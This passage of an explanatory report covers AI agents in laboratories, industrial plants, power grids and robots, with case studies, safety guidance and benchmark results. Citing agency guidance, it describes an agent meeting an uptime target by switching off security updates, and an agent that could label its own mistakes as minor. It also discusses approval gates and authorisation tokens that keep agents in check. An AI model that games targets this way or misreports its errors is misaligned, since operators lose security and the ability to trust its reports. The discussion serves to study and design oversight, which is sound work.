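That is the right kind of test, but six successes say little about how often the system would fail. If its true failure rate is *f*, and each fault is an independent test, the chance of blocking all six is

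(1 − *f*)⁶

If the true failure rate were 39%, six successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, so at 95% confidence the six successes can only rule out failure rates above about 39%. To bring that limit below 1%, the team would need about 300 successes in a row. The same calculation for QuEra's 43 spontaneous mode jumps gives an upper limit of about 7%.

The six faults aren't a random sample of everything that could go wrong, although the formula assumes they are. A program that detects a missing plate once will probably detect it again, so the failure rate for these faults may be close to zero. The failure rate is more uncertain for faults the researchers didn't think of, such as a plate in the right position with the wrong samples in it.

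The agent then tested how a response changed with dose, using a coloured dye in place of a drug. In the first run, the highest concentrations saturated the reading, and the curve fitted the data poorly. The agent threw the plate away, halved the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and repeated the experiment on a fresh plate. It accepted the second result without human input.

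An expert would probably have done the same, and the team had designed the workflow to allow it, but no device limit was relevant to this decision. The elmerdata.ai essay distinguishes between the authority to judge a measurement, to use another plate and to change the experiment, and notes that the published account doesn't explain how the researchers limited each. This hardly matters when the experiment uses a dye and a cheap plate, but if it used the last of a patient's tissue, the lab would want to decide beforehand whether the agent may start again.

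Song's set-up at the University of Washington shows that MHS leaves this choice to the lab. His agent monitors a reaction that copies DNA, detects when the curve has reached the right point, and asks the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher says yes, the agent ends the reaction and cools the sample to 4 °C.

### Bubbles at Genentech

The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS for the protein measurement described at the start of this section. Claude had to find good pipetting speeds, and settled on about 140 microlitres a second for water and 10 for the thicker protein solution. The company's automation experts considered these speeds reasonable. Claude also recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a pipette tip.

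Claude could not deal with bubbles, which form easily in thick liquids. They change the volume that the pipette draws up, interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface and spoil the final optical reading. When a bubble caused an error, Claude tried again in the same well with different settings, which stirred the liquid and made more bubbles.

Claude treated the error as a software fault and didn't recognise the physical process behind it. It retried with new settings, which is often sensible when a program fails because the failed attempt usually leaves the program unchanged, but here each attempt changed the liquid in the well. After the researchers told it to move to a clean well and mix less, it did so for the rest of the run, and they saved the lesson as a reusable instruction.

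Better limits in the driver might not have helped, since every retry could have used a permitted speed and volume. The building controller's range check has the same weakness, since it would let an occupied floor cool to 12 °C. A rule such as "after one bubble error, change wells" would work, but someone has to know about bubbles to write it. Cristian Ponce, who runs the laboratory automation company Tetsuwan Scientific, says in Mint's *Anthropic’s new AI system lets lab machines talk to each other* that even pipetting requires specific programming for the liquid's viscosity, the speed of drawing it up and the position of the pipette.

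Claude could learn this lesson because it can be stated in one sentence. More broadly, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude learns about the physical world through text and images, so its spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight.

### Programs that run without the agent

Claude designed and tested QuEra's laser recovery program, but the finished version follows fixed rules and makes no calls to a language model. Anthropic saw something similar in its own tests. Claude adjusted a laser, used a camera to see where the beam went, and repeated this until it understood the effect. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser with a single command.

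Working this way lets engineers read the program and test it hundreds of times before relying on it, and the program doesn't have to wait for a model's output. QuEra's program supervises electronics that respond within microseconds, too fast for any language model to supervise directly. The arrangement resembles the second level in Neubauer and colleagues' list for buildings, where a person reviews the model's code before use. Once running, however, the program performs closed-loop control, and a count of only the agents at work in QuEra's lab would omit it.

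The agent tested far more failures than the human team had time for, so its program covers more of them, but the program is fixed and has no response to a new one. If QuEra replaces a part of the laser, someone may have to bring the agent back or repair code that nobody on the staff wrote.

Not all the pilots fit this pattern, contrary to the blog post by noze. Carnegie Mellon's agent judged results during the experiment, and QuEra's tuning process still uses Claude as it runs. Automata (2026), a laboratory automation company, describes an intermediate arrangement. Its ordinary software runs the lab and calls Claude when there is a problem, such as a plate left in the wrong slot. Claude diagnoses the problem and proposes a recovery, which the company's software assesses before acting on it.

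A University of Maryland group uses a language-model agent to run experiments on trapped ions, and it also has software check what the agent proposes. The software blocks any hardware command that lacks an authorisation token tied to the command's exact contents. A person can issue the token for a sensitive action. For other actions, software first runs the agent's script in a simulation and checks each operation against safety limits. If anyone changes a command after approval, the token no longer matches and the software blocks the command. The method depends on what the simulation includes. If the simulation left out bubbles, the method would have approved Genentech's retries.

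### Who has checked the results

QuEra, Carnegie Mellon and Genentech reported their own results as part of a product launch. They included failures as well as successes, which makes their accounts more credible, but some details conflict. Tetsuwan Scientific says its improved model of pipetting beat the manufacturer's figures in 33 of 45 sessions, while Anthropic says 31. As the elmerdata.ai essay also notes, Anthropic describes an agent that found bubbles in a tube, located a centrifuge on the network and sent it commands. Tetsuwan says the system messaged a person, who carried the samples to the centrifuge and back.

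Tetsuwan also found that about a third of the variation in its pipetting data came from liquid evaporating at the edges of the plates. The robots had worked properly, so an error like this could pass every equipment check and still lead an agent to a false conclusion.

Other research groups have reported promising results with quantum hardware. The Maryland agent found a way to cancel magnetic interference from the power supply, which extended the time an ion held its quantum state from about 180 microseconds to 1.5 milliseconds. *Automating quantum computing laboratory experiments with an agent-based AI framework* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues) reports that its agents matched expert scientists at calibration. *Case Study* (Yankelevich, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents calibrating superconducting quantum circuits. Two of its five authors work at OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol they tested.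 These groups have expertise that an outside tester might lack, but none is independent of the system it reports on.

In 2023, researchers at A-Lab, an automated materials laboratory in California, reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days without human direction. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, outside researchers then questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction followed. These objections would apply even if the robots had mixed and heated the powders as instructed, so an independent test of a laboratory agent has to examine the material produced as well as whether the machines followed their commands.

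## How AI enters the control of power grids and industrial plants

The operators of a gas plant or a power grid can't throw away a failed experiment and repeat it, as Carnegie Mellon's agent could with a plate, because the process keeps running while they correct a mistake. A bad mistake can injure workers or leave a city without power. Engineers have therefore built the control systems in layers, with limits on what each layer may change. What an AI system can do to a plant depends largely on which layer it is added to.

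### Layers of control

Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. It is organised in layers. In a tank heated by steam, for example, a sensor measures the temperature and an actuator, here a motorised valve, lets in steam. A local controller compares the reading with the target temperature, called the setpoint, and adjusts the valve several times a second. Above it, a supervisory system gathers readings from hundreds of controllers, shows alarms to the operators and sends down new setpoints. Scheduling software works out how much the plant should produce. On a power grid, the equivalent of scheduling is dispatch, which sets how much each power station should generate.

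Safety interlocks are separate from these controls. If the pressure in the tank gets too high, an interlock closes the steam valve regardless of the commands from the controller or the operator. It normally has its own sensor and logic, so a fault in the ordinary controls doesn't disable it. Protective relays do a similar job on a grid. When a tree falls on a power line, a relay detects the surge in current and opens a circuit breaker.

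The time available to respond differs greatly between layers. These are typical engineering values, and they vary from site to site:

| Layer | Example | Typical response time |
|---|---|---|
| Protection and interlocks | Disconnecting a damaged power line | About 0.1 seconds on a high-voltage grid, up to a few seconds in a process plant |
| Local controller | Holding a tank at its set temperature | 0.01 to 1 second |
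| Supervisory system | Updating readings and sending setpoints | 1 to 10 seconds |
| Grid dispatch | Telling power stations how much to generate | 5 to 15 minutes |
| Plant scheduling and business planning | Deciding what to produce next week | Hours to months |

In December 2025, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate, the US and Australian cyber security agencies, worked with partners in five other countries to publish guidance on AI in operational technology. They say most of today's machine learning is used in the operational layers, where models predict equipment failures or spot unusual readings. Language models typically work in the business layers above, sometimes on data copied out of the plant.

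### Too slow below, too variable above

The chiller-control system that Neubauer and colleagues cite needed about two seconds per decision, about 20 times as long as a high-voltage grid usually has to disconnect a damaged line. A local controller that acts every tenth of a second would act 20 times before the model gave its first answer. But dispatch every five minutes leaves time for about 150 such decisions in a row, so speed alone wouldn't rule out using a language model in the upper layers of control.

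Developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different answers. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at the equipment maker Siemens Energy, writes in POWER that this variation may be welcome when someone is drafting a report but is a risk in a process plant.

An ordinary controller for the steam valve might follow a rule like this:

valve opening = 40% + 5% × (setpoint − reading)

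Every time the tank cools by 0.1 degrees, the valve opens by another half a percentage point. Engineers can use this rule to calculate whether the temperature will settle or swing back and forth. A language model's responses are not guaranteed to be this consistent. Turning down its randomness makes it give the same output for identical inputs, but plant readings are rarely identical, and the model might respond quite differently to 79.9 degrees than to 80.0.

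Engineers can avoid both problems by having the model write an ordinary control program in advance, as Claude did for QuEra's laser. However, any mistake in the program will recur until someone finds it. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate ask plants to include points where a person can intervene whenever AI updates control logic.

### Advice, settings and direct control

Suppose the tank should run slightly cooler. An AI system could advise the operator to lower the setpoint from 80 to 78 degrees. It could itself send the new setpoint to the local controller, within a range that engineers have fixed at 75 to 85 degrees. Or it could replace the local controller and move the steam valve directly.

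Only the advice needs a person to carry it out. An AI that sends setpoints and an AI that moves the valve can both perform closed-loop control, but their risks differ. An AI that sends setpoints can at worst choose a poor temperature between 75 and 85 for this tank, because the ordinary controller still keeps the process steady. An AI that moves the valve must also keep the process steady itself. Fixed limits give weaker protection where several settings interact, since a pressure and a temperature that are each within range may be dangerous together.

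Grid operators mostly use AI for advice. Yousu Chen, a power-systems engineer at the US government laboratory PNNL, says operators want tools that predict what is coming and then recommend what to do (PNNL, 2024). NLR's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), a set of slides from another US energy laboratory, introduces eGridGPT, a chatbot for control rooms. According to the slides, an experienced operator handles an alarm by recalling a similar case, testing a response in a simulation and then changing the dispatch. The chatbot is meant to speed up the first two steps, and the operator still orders the change.

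The research organisation RAND studied AI software that automatically adjusts heating and cooling settings in commercial and industrial buildings, which it compares to cruise control. In a model of one bitterly cold week in Europe, the software more than doubled the grid's energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. AI that moves electricity use to cheaper hours improved reserves but barely changed prices, and automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing. These results are estimates of what the software might be worth if it worked as intended.

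### The Fadhili gas plant

In October 2025, the Japanese automation company Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its AI agents were directly controlling part of Fadhili, a major gas plant in Saudi Arabia that belongs to the oil company Aramco.

The agents run the acid gas removal unit. Raw natural gas can contain carbon dioxide and hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous. The unit washes the gas with a liquid containing amines, chemicals that bind to both impurities, then uses steam to drive the impurities out so the liquid can be reused. Using more amine and steam makes the gas cleaner but costs more. A plant that can't hold the process steady has to keep impurities well below the permitted limit, so steadier control can save money by letting the plant run closer to it.

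These agents are reinforcement learning programs, not language models. They try actions, receive a score for the results and gradually come to favour the actions that score well. They take in plant measurements and put out control actions, without using text. Yokogawa developed the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

Trial and error on a live gas plant would be dangerous, so Yokogawa first built a simulator of the plant and trained the agents there. Its engineers then evaluated the agents' reliability. According to Engineer Live's *AI agency*, the simulated tests covered a wide range of disturbances and the agents' behaviour near operating limits. Yokogawa introduced the agents to the real plant in three phases, section by section, until they controlled the core of the process. It connected them through the plant's existing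 control system and left the interlocks in place, which should still shut the unit down if an agent pushes it beyond safe limits.

Engineer Live also writes that the algorithm needs no predefined model of the process, but the simulator is itself a model of the plant. If it models the amine's behavior on a very hot day incorrectly, for instance, the agents may have learned the wrong response. Yokogawa defines this kind of AI as able to handle unfamiliar situations only "to a certain extent".

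In the initial results, the plant used 10–15% less amine and steam and around 5% less power, ran more steadily and needed significantly less manual intervention. Yokogawa was still evaluating the system when it published these results, and it didn't give the length of the test or describe the controls that the agents replaced. A 10% saving would be more impressive against a well-tuned modern controller than against an ageing one. A count of how often the interlocks activated, before and after the agents were introduced, would be more useful for judging safety than any of the efficiency figures.

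Fadhili is good evidence that a learned controller can run a large, hazardous process, at least when supported by years of engineering practice, but it doesn't show that a language model could do the same.

### Products that advise, and one that may act

The US company Emerson sells control systems to power stations and waterworks, and its new Ovation AI Agents only advise. Automation World describes five of them. One sorts alarms during an alarm flood, when hundreds can arrive at once, and picks out the most critical. Another monitors the local controllers for faults such as oscillation, where a valve keeps overshooting in both directions, and sends recommendations to engineers for review. The others help with operating sequences, maintenance and finding the causes of faults.

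Emerson describes the agents as working autonomously, which is true of the monitoring they do in the background without being prompted, but a person makes any change to the plant. Their advice can still cause harm. If the alarm agent ranks a real gas leak 40th on its list, the operator may not read far enough to see it.

On 21 October 2026 Schneider Electric, NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced AI agents for industrial plants. Chemical Processing reports that the agents will run on computers close to the plant, where they will identify problems, assess the likely effects and "recommend or initiate corrective actions". The first uses are control-system monitoring, cyber security and energy saving. The companies say staff will keep control of critical decisions.

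"Initiate" could cover very different actions. An agent that opens a repair ticket changes a database, one that restarts a frozen server may briefly leave operators without their screens, and one that lowers a furnace's setpoint to save energy changes the process. The report of the announcement doesn't specify which of these the agents may do alone, so a buyer would need a list of permitted write actions before deciding how much supervision the agents need.

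The companies also point to CMPC Chile, a pulp and paper producer that has used Schneider's monitoring system for three years. That system tracks whether the control computers are healthy and available. The new agents can build on it, but those three years did not include agents taking corrective action.

### What ADNOC has agreed to

ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, signed an agreement with OpenAI and the technology company G42 on 2 November 2026. The published terms describe something closer to office work than to "physical AI", meaning AI that operates in the physical world. The Indian Express presented the agreement as a sign that physical AI is coming.

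Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel* describes two initial uses. The first is planning how to develop an oilfield. ADNOC currently studies the rock, the surface equipment and the economics one after another. The new system will combine these studies, which ADNOC expects to cut the work from months to hours. In the second use, agents will continuously forecast supply, demand, prices and margins, and estimate each barrel's value before it is pumped.

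Neither job requires an agent to move a valve. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, ADNOC says the platform will support its experts, "who will retain oversight of consequential decisions". As described, the platform would work in advisory mode, in the slow business layers. But the public accounts don't define "consequential" or list the systems that agents can write to, so they don't show what ADNOC might allow later.

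Advice at this level can have larger physical effects than controlling a single unit. If a plan puts 30 wells in the wrong places, nobody can move them, and the error may take years to show.

ADNOC's agreement with Microsoft a year earlier sounds more ambitious. According to WAM's *ADNOC, Masdar, XRG, Microsoft to advance AI for energy, energy for AI* (2025), the two companies will develop agents "to drive autonomous operations". But the announcement doesn't name any equipment the agents would control, so it is weak evidence of how far ADNOC has gone.

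### RAND's simulated grid

A grid may not work well as a whole even if every AI system on it works well by itself. In the RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (2025), Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues tested this with a game adapted from earlier research. Some players generate power and try to keep their costs down. Others, called load aggregators, earn money by supplying customers. Everyone pays a heavy penalty when generation and consumption don't match. The grid's performance is measured as the customers' benefit minus the cost of generation and the penalty.

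In each round the game picks one player at random, who may then change how much power to produce or take. The player usually chooses the option with the best payoff but occasionally picks a worse one. The probability of choosing option *a* is

Pr(*a*) = exp(*T* × *u*(*a*)) / Σ exp(*T* × *u*(*b*))

Here *u*(*a*) is the payoff from option *a*, and the sum runs over every option *b* the player can consider. *T* sets how strongly the player favours the best option. If *T* × *u* is 5 lower for one option than for the best, the player picks that option about 0.7% as often as the best.

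Tapia and colleagues then gave some players one of four advantages meant to represent AI: considering every option instead of only those close to the current one, getting more turns, losing contact with the network less often, or choosing the best option more reliably. They tested each advantage with between one and about a dozen players of each type, and ran every case 50 times for 1,000 rounds.

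Only the wider choice of options caused problems. With one or three AI-enabled players of each type, the grid approached its best performance and stayed there. With six or more of each, a growing number of runs moved towards a much worse state, with a score about 300 times further below zero.

The cause was the occasional bad choice. Suppose a conventional player can change its output by at most 5 megawatts in a turn, while an AI-enabled player can change it by 100. If a conventional player makes a mistake, the next player can cancel it. A 100-megawatt mistake would take conventional players 20 turns to undo, and another AI-enabled player might make a second mistake before they finish.

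In the simulation, operators without AI calculate their payoffs correctly but can't move far enough to repair the damage. RAND's popular summary instead says they struggled to make sense of unexpected moves by operators with AI, but the simulation doesn't include any such confusion.

The result is far from a forecast for real grids. The model represents AI as a longer list of options, and the study used no trained system. The working paper hasn't been peer reviewed. The model leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, so a lower score doesn't mean a blackout.

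A more basic problem is that every player in the original game could consider every option, so adding AI-enabled players brought the model closer to that game. Tapia and colleagues couldn't fully reproduce the original game's published results, and their own version of it already tended to slide into the bad state. The finding may show that this algorithm is unstable unless most players are restricted, which would matter little to a grid operator.

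Still, the mechanism is plausible, and a simple safeguard would be to limit how far an AI system may move a setting in one step. In the simulations, restricting every player to small changes eliminated the bad slide, but the final score was roughly 60 times further below zero than with a few AI-enabled players. Tapia and colleagues think a wider limit might recover some of the loss.

### What the agencies recommend

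In December 2025 guidance, CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise owners to assess whether a plant needs AI at all and to consider established technology first. They advise owners who go ahead to ask suppliers where a product contains AI, whether it needs an internet connection and how to switch the AI off. Owners should then test the AI away from the live plant, first on simple set-ups and later with real hardware.

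The agencies prefer that a plant push data out to the AI system rather than give the system a permanent connection into the control network. This works for a model that predicts pump failures, because it only needs readings. An AI system that changes setpoints needs a way into that network, which attackers could also use.

The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person can approve or stop its actions. They write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The plant should also be able to return to ordinary automation or manual operation if the AI fails or its performance drops below a set threshold.

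Staff need to know how often the AI is wrong, but a low error rate can mislead them when real faults are rare. Suppose a system checks 10,000 readings a day and one of them shows a real fault. If the system wrongly flags just 0.1% of the healthy readings, it will raise about ten false alarms for every real one. Operators may start to ignore the system. The guidance lists distraction from false alarms as a risk, along with overreliance on AI.

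Fadhili followed much of this advice. It used a simulator, proceeded in phases and left the interlocks unchanged. But nobody approves each control action, because the system acts too quickly for that. The guidance recommends that owners limit control without such approval but doesn't forbid it, so whether Fadhili complies depends on how readily its operators can notice a problem and take over.

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with CISA and four other agencies. The guidance deals mainly with agents built on language models. It advises organisations to use these agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. It also recommends that a person approve any high-impact action, and that the system's designers or operators decide which actions count as high-impact,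 because an agent making that decision could classify its own mistakes as minor.

The agencies give the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible. It might switch off security updates because they require a restart. The agent would meet its target, and its operators might see good uptime figures until someone attacked the system. In a power station, the same kind of target could lead an agent to put off maintenance.

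The May guidance also recommends expanding an agent's autonomy in stages as evidence builds up. This is hard to reconcile with the limit to low-risk tasks, since success at sorting maintenance requests is little evidence of how an agent would run a boiler. The agencies don't say what evidence would justify giving an agent higher-risk tasks. Until standards mature, they put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

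Both documents are advice with no legal force. Whether the Schneider agents follow them depends on what "initiate" turns out to mean at each plant.

### Caution and the case for more automation

Operators have financial as well as safety reasons for caution. Koch writes that one mistake in starting up an offshore oilfield can cost as much as a week of production. A week is about 2% of a year, so if an AI system raised annual output by 1%, one such mistake every two years would cancel the gain. A plant can also go years without a serious emergency, which leaves little data for training an AI system to handle one.

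Industrial companies also had trouble verifying what AI agents would do, handling their varying outputs and finding standards for qualifying them, according to a 2026 study cited by TechTarget. TechTarget concludes that industrial agents currently coordinate work, such as finding a spare part or assigning a technician, more than they control machines.

Suppliers answer that the present arrangement won't last. Koch, whose company sells these systems, argues that experienced operators are retiring faster than they can pass on what they know, while plants are becoming more complex. E&E News reported that researchers at the French operator RTE and the US Electric Power Research Institute expect renewable energy and electric cars to make the grid too fast and complicated for people to manage unaided. If they are right, an AI system should be compared with a newer operator who has more to monitor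 than operators do today.

That is a strong argument for giving operators more help, but it doesn't show which kind they need. Better advice might be enough for dispatch, where a person has minutes to decide. Relying on AI can also worsen the shortage it is supposed to relieve, because staff who rarely run a plant by hand lose the skills they would need if the AI failed.

Aker BP plans to start production in 2027 at Yggdrasil, an oil and gas project more than 150 kilometres off Norway. It plans to run the project's three platforms from a control room in Stavanger, and two of them would normally have nobody on board. The company eventually wants to start up the platforms with one button. Conventional automation that follows a fixed sequence could do much of this. The AI systems that Koch describes for the project mostly flag anomalies and recommend actions, and he calls fully autonomous operation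 a long-term vision.

Unstaffed offshore platforms keep people away from fires and helicopter flights, but they also remove one way of checking the AI. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate suggest that staff compare its output with other evidence, including their own senses. An operator in Stavanger who doubts a warning about a pump can check another sensor, but can't walk over and listen to the pump.

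## Robots and vehicles run by learned models

The operator in Stavanger can't replace the pump either. Software can stop it, close the valves on both sides and order a new one, but a person or machine has to undo the bolts, lift the old pump out and line the new one up with its motor. Most infrastructure needs physical work like this. For example, someone has to lay a cable before a control system can send power through it. If an agent can't hire a person for the job, it needs a machine that can do it.

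Factories have used robots for decades, mostly with fixed programs. A welding robot moves to the same points every time, which works because each car body arrives in the same place. Nobody can write out in advance the movements a robot would need to work on a pump whose bolts have rusted and whose pipes have shifted. Learned models are meant to handle this kind of variation by choosing movements based on what the cameras show.

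### From camera images to movement

A vision-language-action model takes images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. For example, a single robot arm with a gripper might be given the instruction "put the red handle in the tray".

1. Cameras above the table and on the arm's wrist take pictures. The model receives these with the instruction, and usually with the current angles of the arm's joints.
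2. The model converts the pictures and words into numbers and combines them, so that "red handle" becomes linked to one part of the image.
3. It outputs a short sequence of movements. Each might consist of seven numbers: three to shift the gripper, three to turn it and one to open or close it.
4. A faster controller turns each movement into motor commands and corrects the motors hundreds of times a second.
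5. The cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

RT-2, an early model of this kind, output robot movements as tokens, the small units of text that language models produce. Zhu and Cai explain that this let its developers train one model on both web images and recordings of robots.

Newer models can be small and fast. *TurboVLA* (2026) describes one that runs 32 times a second on a single gaming graphics card, so it can supply a new plan in about 0.03 seconds. In one set of tests, it planned 50 movements at a time, which would last one second on an arm that makes 50 movements a second. If someone nudges the handle during that second, the arm will reach for the old position unless the software replaces the rest of the plan with a new one.

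### Slow planning and fast movement

Small, fast models are usually worse at working out what an unusual request means, so many developers use a slow model to plan and a fast one to control movement. *The jagged frontier gets a body*, Asséo's 2026 article with François Candelon, describes three layers in Helix 02, a system from the US robot maker Figure. The top layer reasons in unfamiliar situations, the middle one turns perception into actions such as grasping, and the bottom one keeps the robot balanced. Figure says the bottom layer is a learned model with 10 million parameters that replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

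The layers have improved at different rates. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's record. It then failed to stop and crashed into a padded barrier.

General-purpose language models can also do the planning, although their developers didn't build them for robots. Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026), in *Claude plays robotics*, gave several of them control of simulated and real robots, at levels ranging from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest score on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tasks. According to Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Astra did very well on tasks such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, but struggled with precise ones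 such as putting tubes in a rack. The best specialised robot models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses. With a few more precision tasks, the benchmark might have ranked another model first.

A test that the firm Artificial Analysis released in November 2026 found a similar gap. Nine language models each wrote code to direct a simulated humanoid, while a separate controller kept it upright. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of its 100 attempts and easily played a toy piano. But none of the models got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 dishwasher trials they placed only five dishes in the rack. The models moved boxes onto shelves only by pressing them between the robot's palms, without using its fingers.

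### Where the training data come from

Language models learned from text that people had already written, but there is no comparable store of robot movements. A video of a mechanic tightening a bolt doesn't record how hard she pulled. OpenVLA, one of the larger open models that Zhu and Cai describe, trained on 970,000 robot episodes. If each lasted 30 seconds, that would be about 8,100 hours, less than one robot would record by running nonstop for a year.

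People can produce more data by operating robots remotely. The Hindustan Times describes a 3,000-square-metre "data factory" in Shanghai where the robot maker AgiBot records remote-controlled robots doing tasks in purpose-built spaces, including a mock convenience store. The recordings fit the robot exactly, but each hour of recording takes at least an hour of a person's time.

Recording people directly is cheaper because it doesn't require a robot. Asimov, a start-up in San Francisco, pays people to wear sensors at work. It also runs a cleaning company whose cleaners wear the sensors. A customer's first three-hour clean is free, and later visits start at $10 an hour, presumably because a model learns less from a second recording of the same kitchen.

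Human hands and robot hands differ, so training a robot on recordings of people still requires some data from the robot itself. *EgoWild2Dex* (2026) combined 538.9 hours of recorded human activity with less than an hour of robot data per task. The two-armed robot succeeded 90–100% of the time on three long tasks, but only 30–40% with objects it hadn't seen. The study also found that human recordings alone weren't enough for long sequences of actions or for coordinating several fingers.

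Simulation is the fastest source of training data, since a computer can run many copies of a movement at once. *RoboCasa365* (2026) offers 365 household tasks in 2,500 simulated kitchens, with more than 600 hours of human demonstrations and 1,600 hours generated by software. But a robot trained this way may learn behaviour that works only in the simulator. Jim Fan, who directs robotics at the chip company NVIDIA, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem, in which the robot performs a practised routine well until it meets a kerb that wasn't in the training. Developers can add obstacles to the simulation, but only the kinds they have thought of.

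How well practice in simulation transfers depends on the task. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) used reinforcement learning on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm. The base model completed only 0.4% of LIBERO's long tasks, so it received too few rewards to learn from them. After training on the other LIBERO tasks, it completed 39.0% of the long ones without having practised them. This was often enough for it to learn from the long tasks directly, and adding them to its training raised its success rate on them to 53.2%.

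The researchers also tested the LIBERO-trained model on a two-armed robot in a different simulator. It picked up objects in 39.9% of episodes, versus 10.7% for the base model, and aligned blocks in 17.0%, versus 13.0%. Most of what it had learned about picking up objects carried over to the new robot, but little of it helped with alignment.

### What the tests measure

*TurboVLA* reports one of the larger recent experiments. The model attempted 40 simulated LIBERO tasks 50 times each and succeeded in 1,952 of 2,000 trials, or 97.6%. On the long tasks, it succeeded 95.2% of the time. In a second simulator, it attempted 50 two-armed tasks 100 times each under normal conditions and 100 times each under randomised conditions, with an average success rate of about 88% in both. The number of trials makes these results precise for those tasks in those simulators.

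A robot model's score in simulation is limited evidence of how it will perform in a real workshop. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* warns that a model trained and tested in the same simulated environment may only have memorised that environment. Scores can also drop sharply when conditions change. In *X2Real* (2026), one model's success rate fell from 53.9% to 34.3% between two test settings.

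Scores on real robots have been lower. RoboChallenge is a public benchmark that runs models on physical robots, with tasks such as placing objects and using tools. In January 2026 a model from the start-up Spirit AI became the first to pass 50%, with a success rate of 50.33% over the benchmark's 30 tasks, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI startup tops global embodied intelligence benchmark* (2026). *StarVLA-α* (2026) later reported 33.6% on 11 tasks with one type of arm, compared with 12.7% for π0.5, a widely used model from the US company Physical Intelligence. The 50.33% and 33.6% scores cover different sets of tasks, so they don't show which model is better.

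General-purpose models score lower still on broad tests, even in simulation. *Конец шоу с гуманоидами* ("The end of the humanoid show"), an opinion column on the Ukrainian finance site Minfin, cites the RoboWild benchmark, on which the best model completed 13.28% of 341 simulated tasks. The column doesn't name the model or explain the scoring. Since 13.28% of 341 is about 45.3, which isn't a whole number of tasks, the score probably averages several attempts at each task or gives some tasks more weight.

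*RobotWorld* (2026) provides better evidence for the same conclusion. It tested five models on 84 tasks with many kinds of robot. OpenAI's Astra completed 16 tasks (19.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 13 (15.5%). On 63 tasks, all five models failed. Each model had only one attempt per task, so a second round could easily reverse the order of the top two, but it would be unlikely to raise the top score from 19% to 60%.

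Low scores may not last. On NVIDIA's leaderboard for RoboLab, another simulated benchmark, a system built around a language model succeeded in 2,579 of 3,000 episodes (86.0%), compared with 57.1% for the next system. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* reports much lower figures for four specialised robot models, between 7.2% and 36.8%. Adding a capable planner may therefore help a great deal on some tasks, though RoboLab's objects can wear out or break only in ways its designers included.

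### One success and a day's work

According to the Hindustan Times article, building a robot to do a task once is much easier than building one to do it hundreds of times a day for years. Some faults appear only with time or in a new place. Agility Robotics found that some of its older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had gradually flexed out of position. A Fauna Robotics robot walked well on almost every surface until it tripped on a rough, high-friction carpet, and the engineers then bought many carpets, according to Understanding Robots.

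A buyer learns more from three other measures: how long the robot works between human interventions, how long each operation takes (the cycle time), and what each completed operation costs. For example, two hypothetical robots that move parts into boxes each cost $10 an hour to own and run. Whenever one fails, it stops for ten minutes while a worker paid $30 an hour clears the fault, and the failed operation doesn't count as completed.

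| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle time | 30 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Success rate | 98% | 99.9% |
| Average time between interventions | 35 minutes | 11.3 hours |
| Completed operations per hour | 84 | 89 |
| Cost per completed operation | 22 cents | 12 cents |

Robot A would look better in a demonstration because it works faster and has about a two-in-three chance of completing 20 operations without a mistake. Over a full shift, though, it completes fewer operations than Robot B, and each operation costs almost twice as much, because Robot A spends over a quarter of its time waiting for a worker. The comparison leaves out broken parts. Including them would make Robot A look worse.

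Few published experiments report these measures, but one by Robocurve comes close. Laurente-Ticong describes a test in which Astra controlled physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, took a median of 16.6 minutes and used $164.34 of AI processing per attempt. The researchers then gave it tools to change the arms' speed and to send several commands without waiting for another model response. With these tools, it succeeded in all 10 attempts, took a median of 4 minutes and used $12.72 of processing per attempt.

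The processing cost per success fell from about $329 to $13, which is still high for standing up three bottles. The model was the same throughout, so the improvement came from the harness, just as SWE-agent's improvement in coding came from its commands. But ten successes in a row only rule out failure rates above about 26%, by the same calculation as for Carnegie Mellon's six faults.

### Prices and numbers

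The average cost of a humanoid from the Chinese manufacturer Unitree fell 72% between 2023 and 2025, from 593,400 yuan to 166,400 yuan, according to the Hindustan Times. Part of the drop may come from Unitree selling a larger share of smaller models, so any one model may not have become 72% cheaper.

A lower price would not make up for Robot A's poor reliability. If its hourly cost fell by 72%, from $10 to $2.80, each operation would still cost about 14 cents, mostly for the worker who clears its faults. Robot B, at full price, would still be cheaper.

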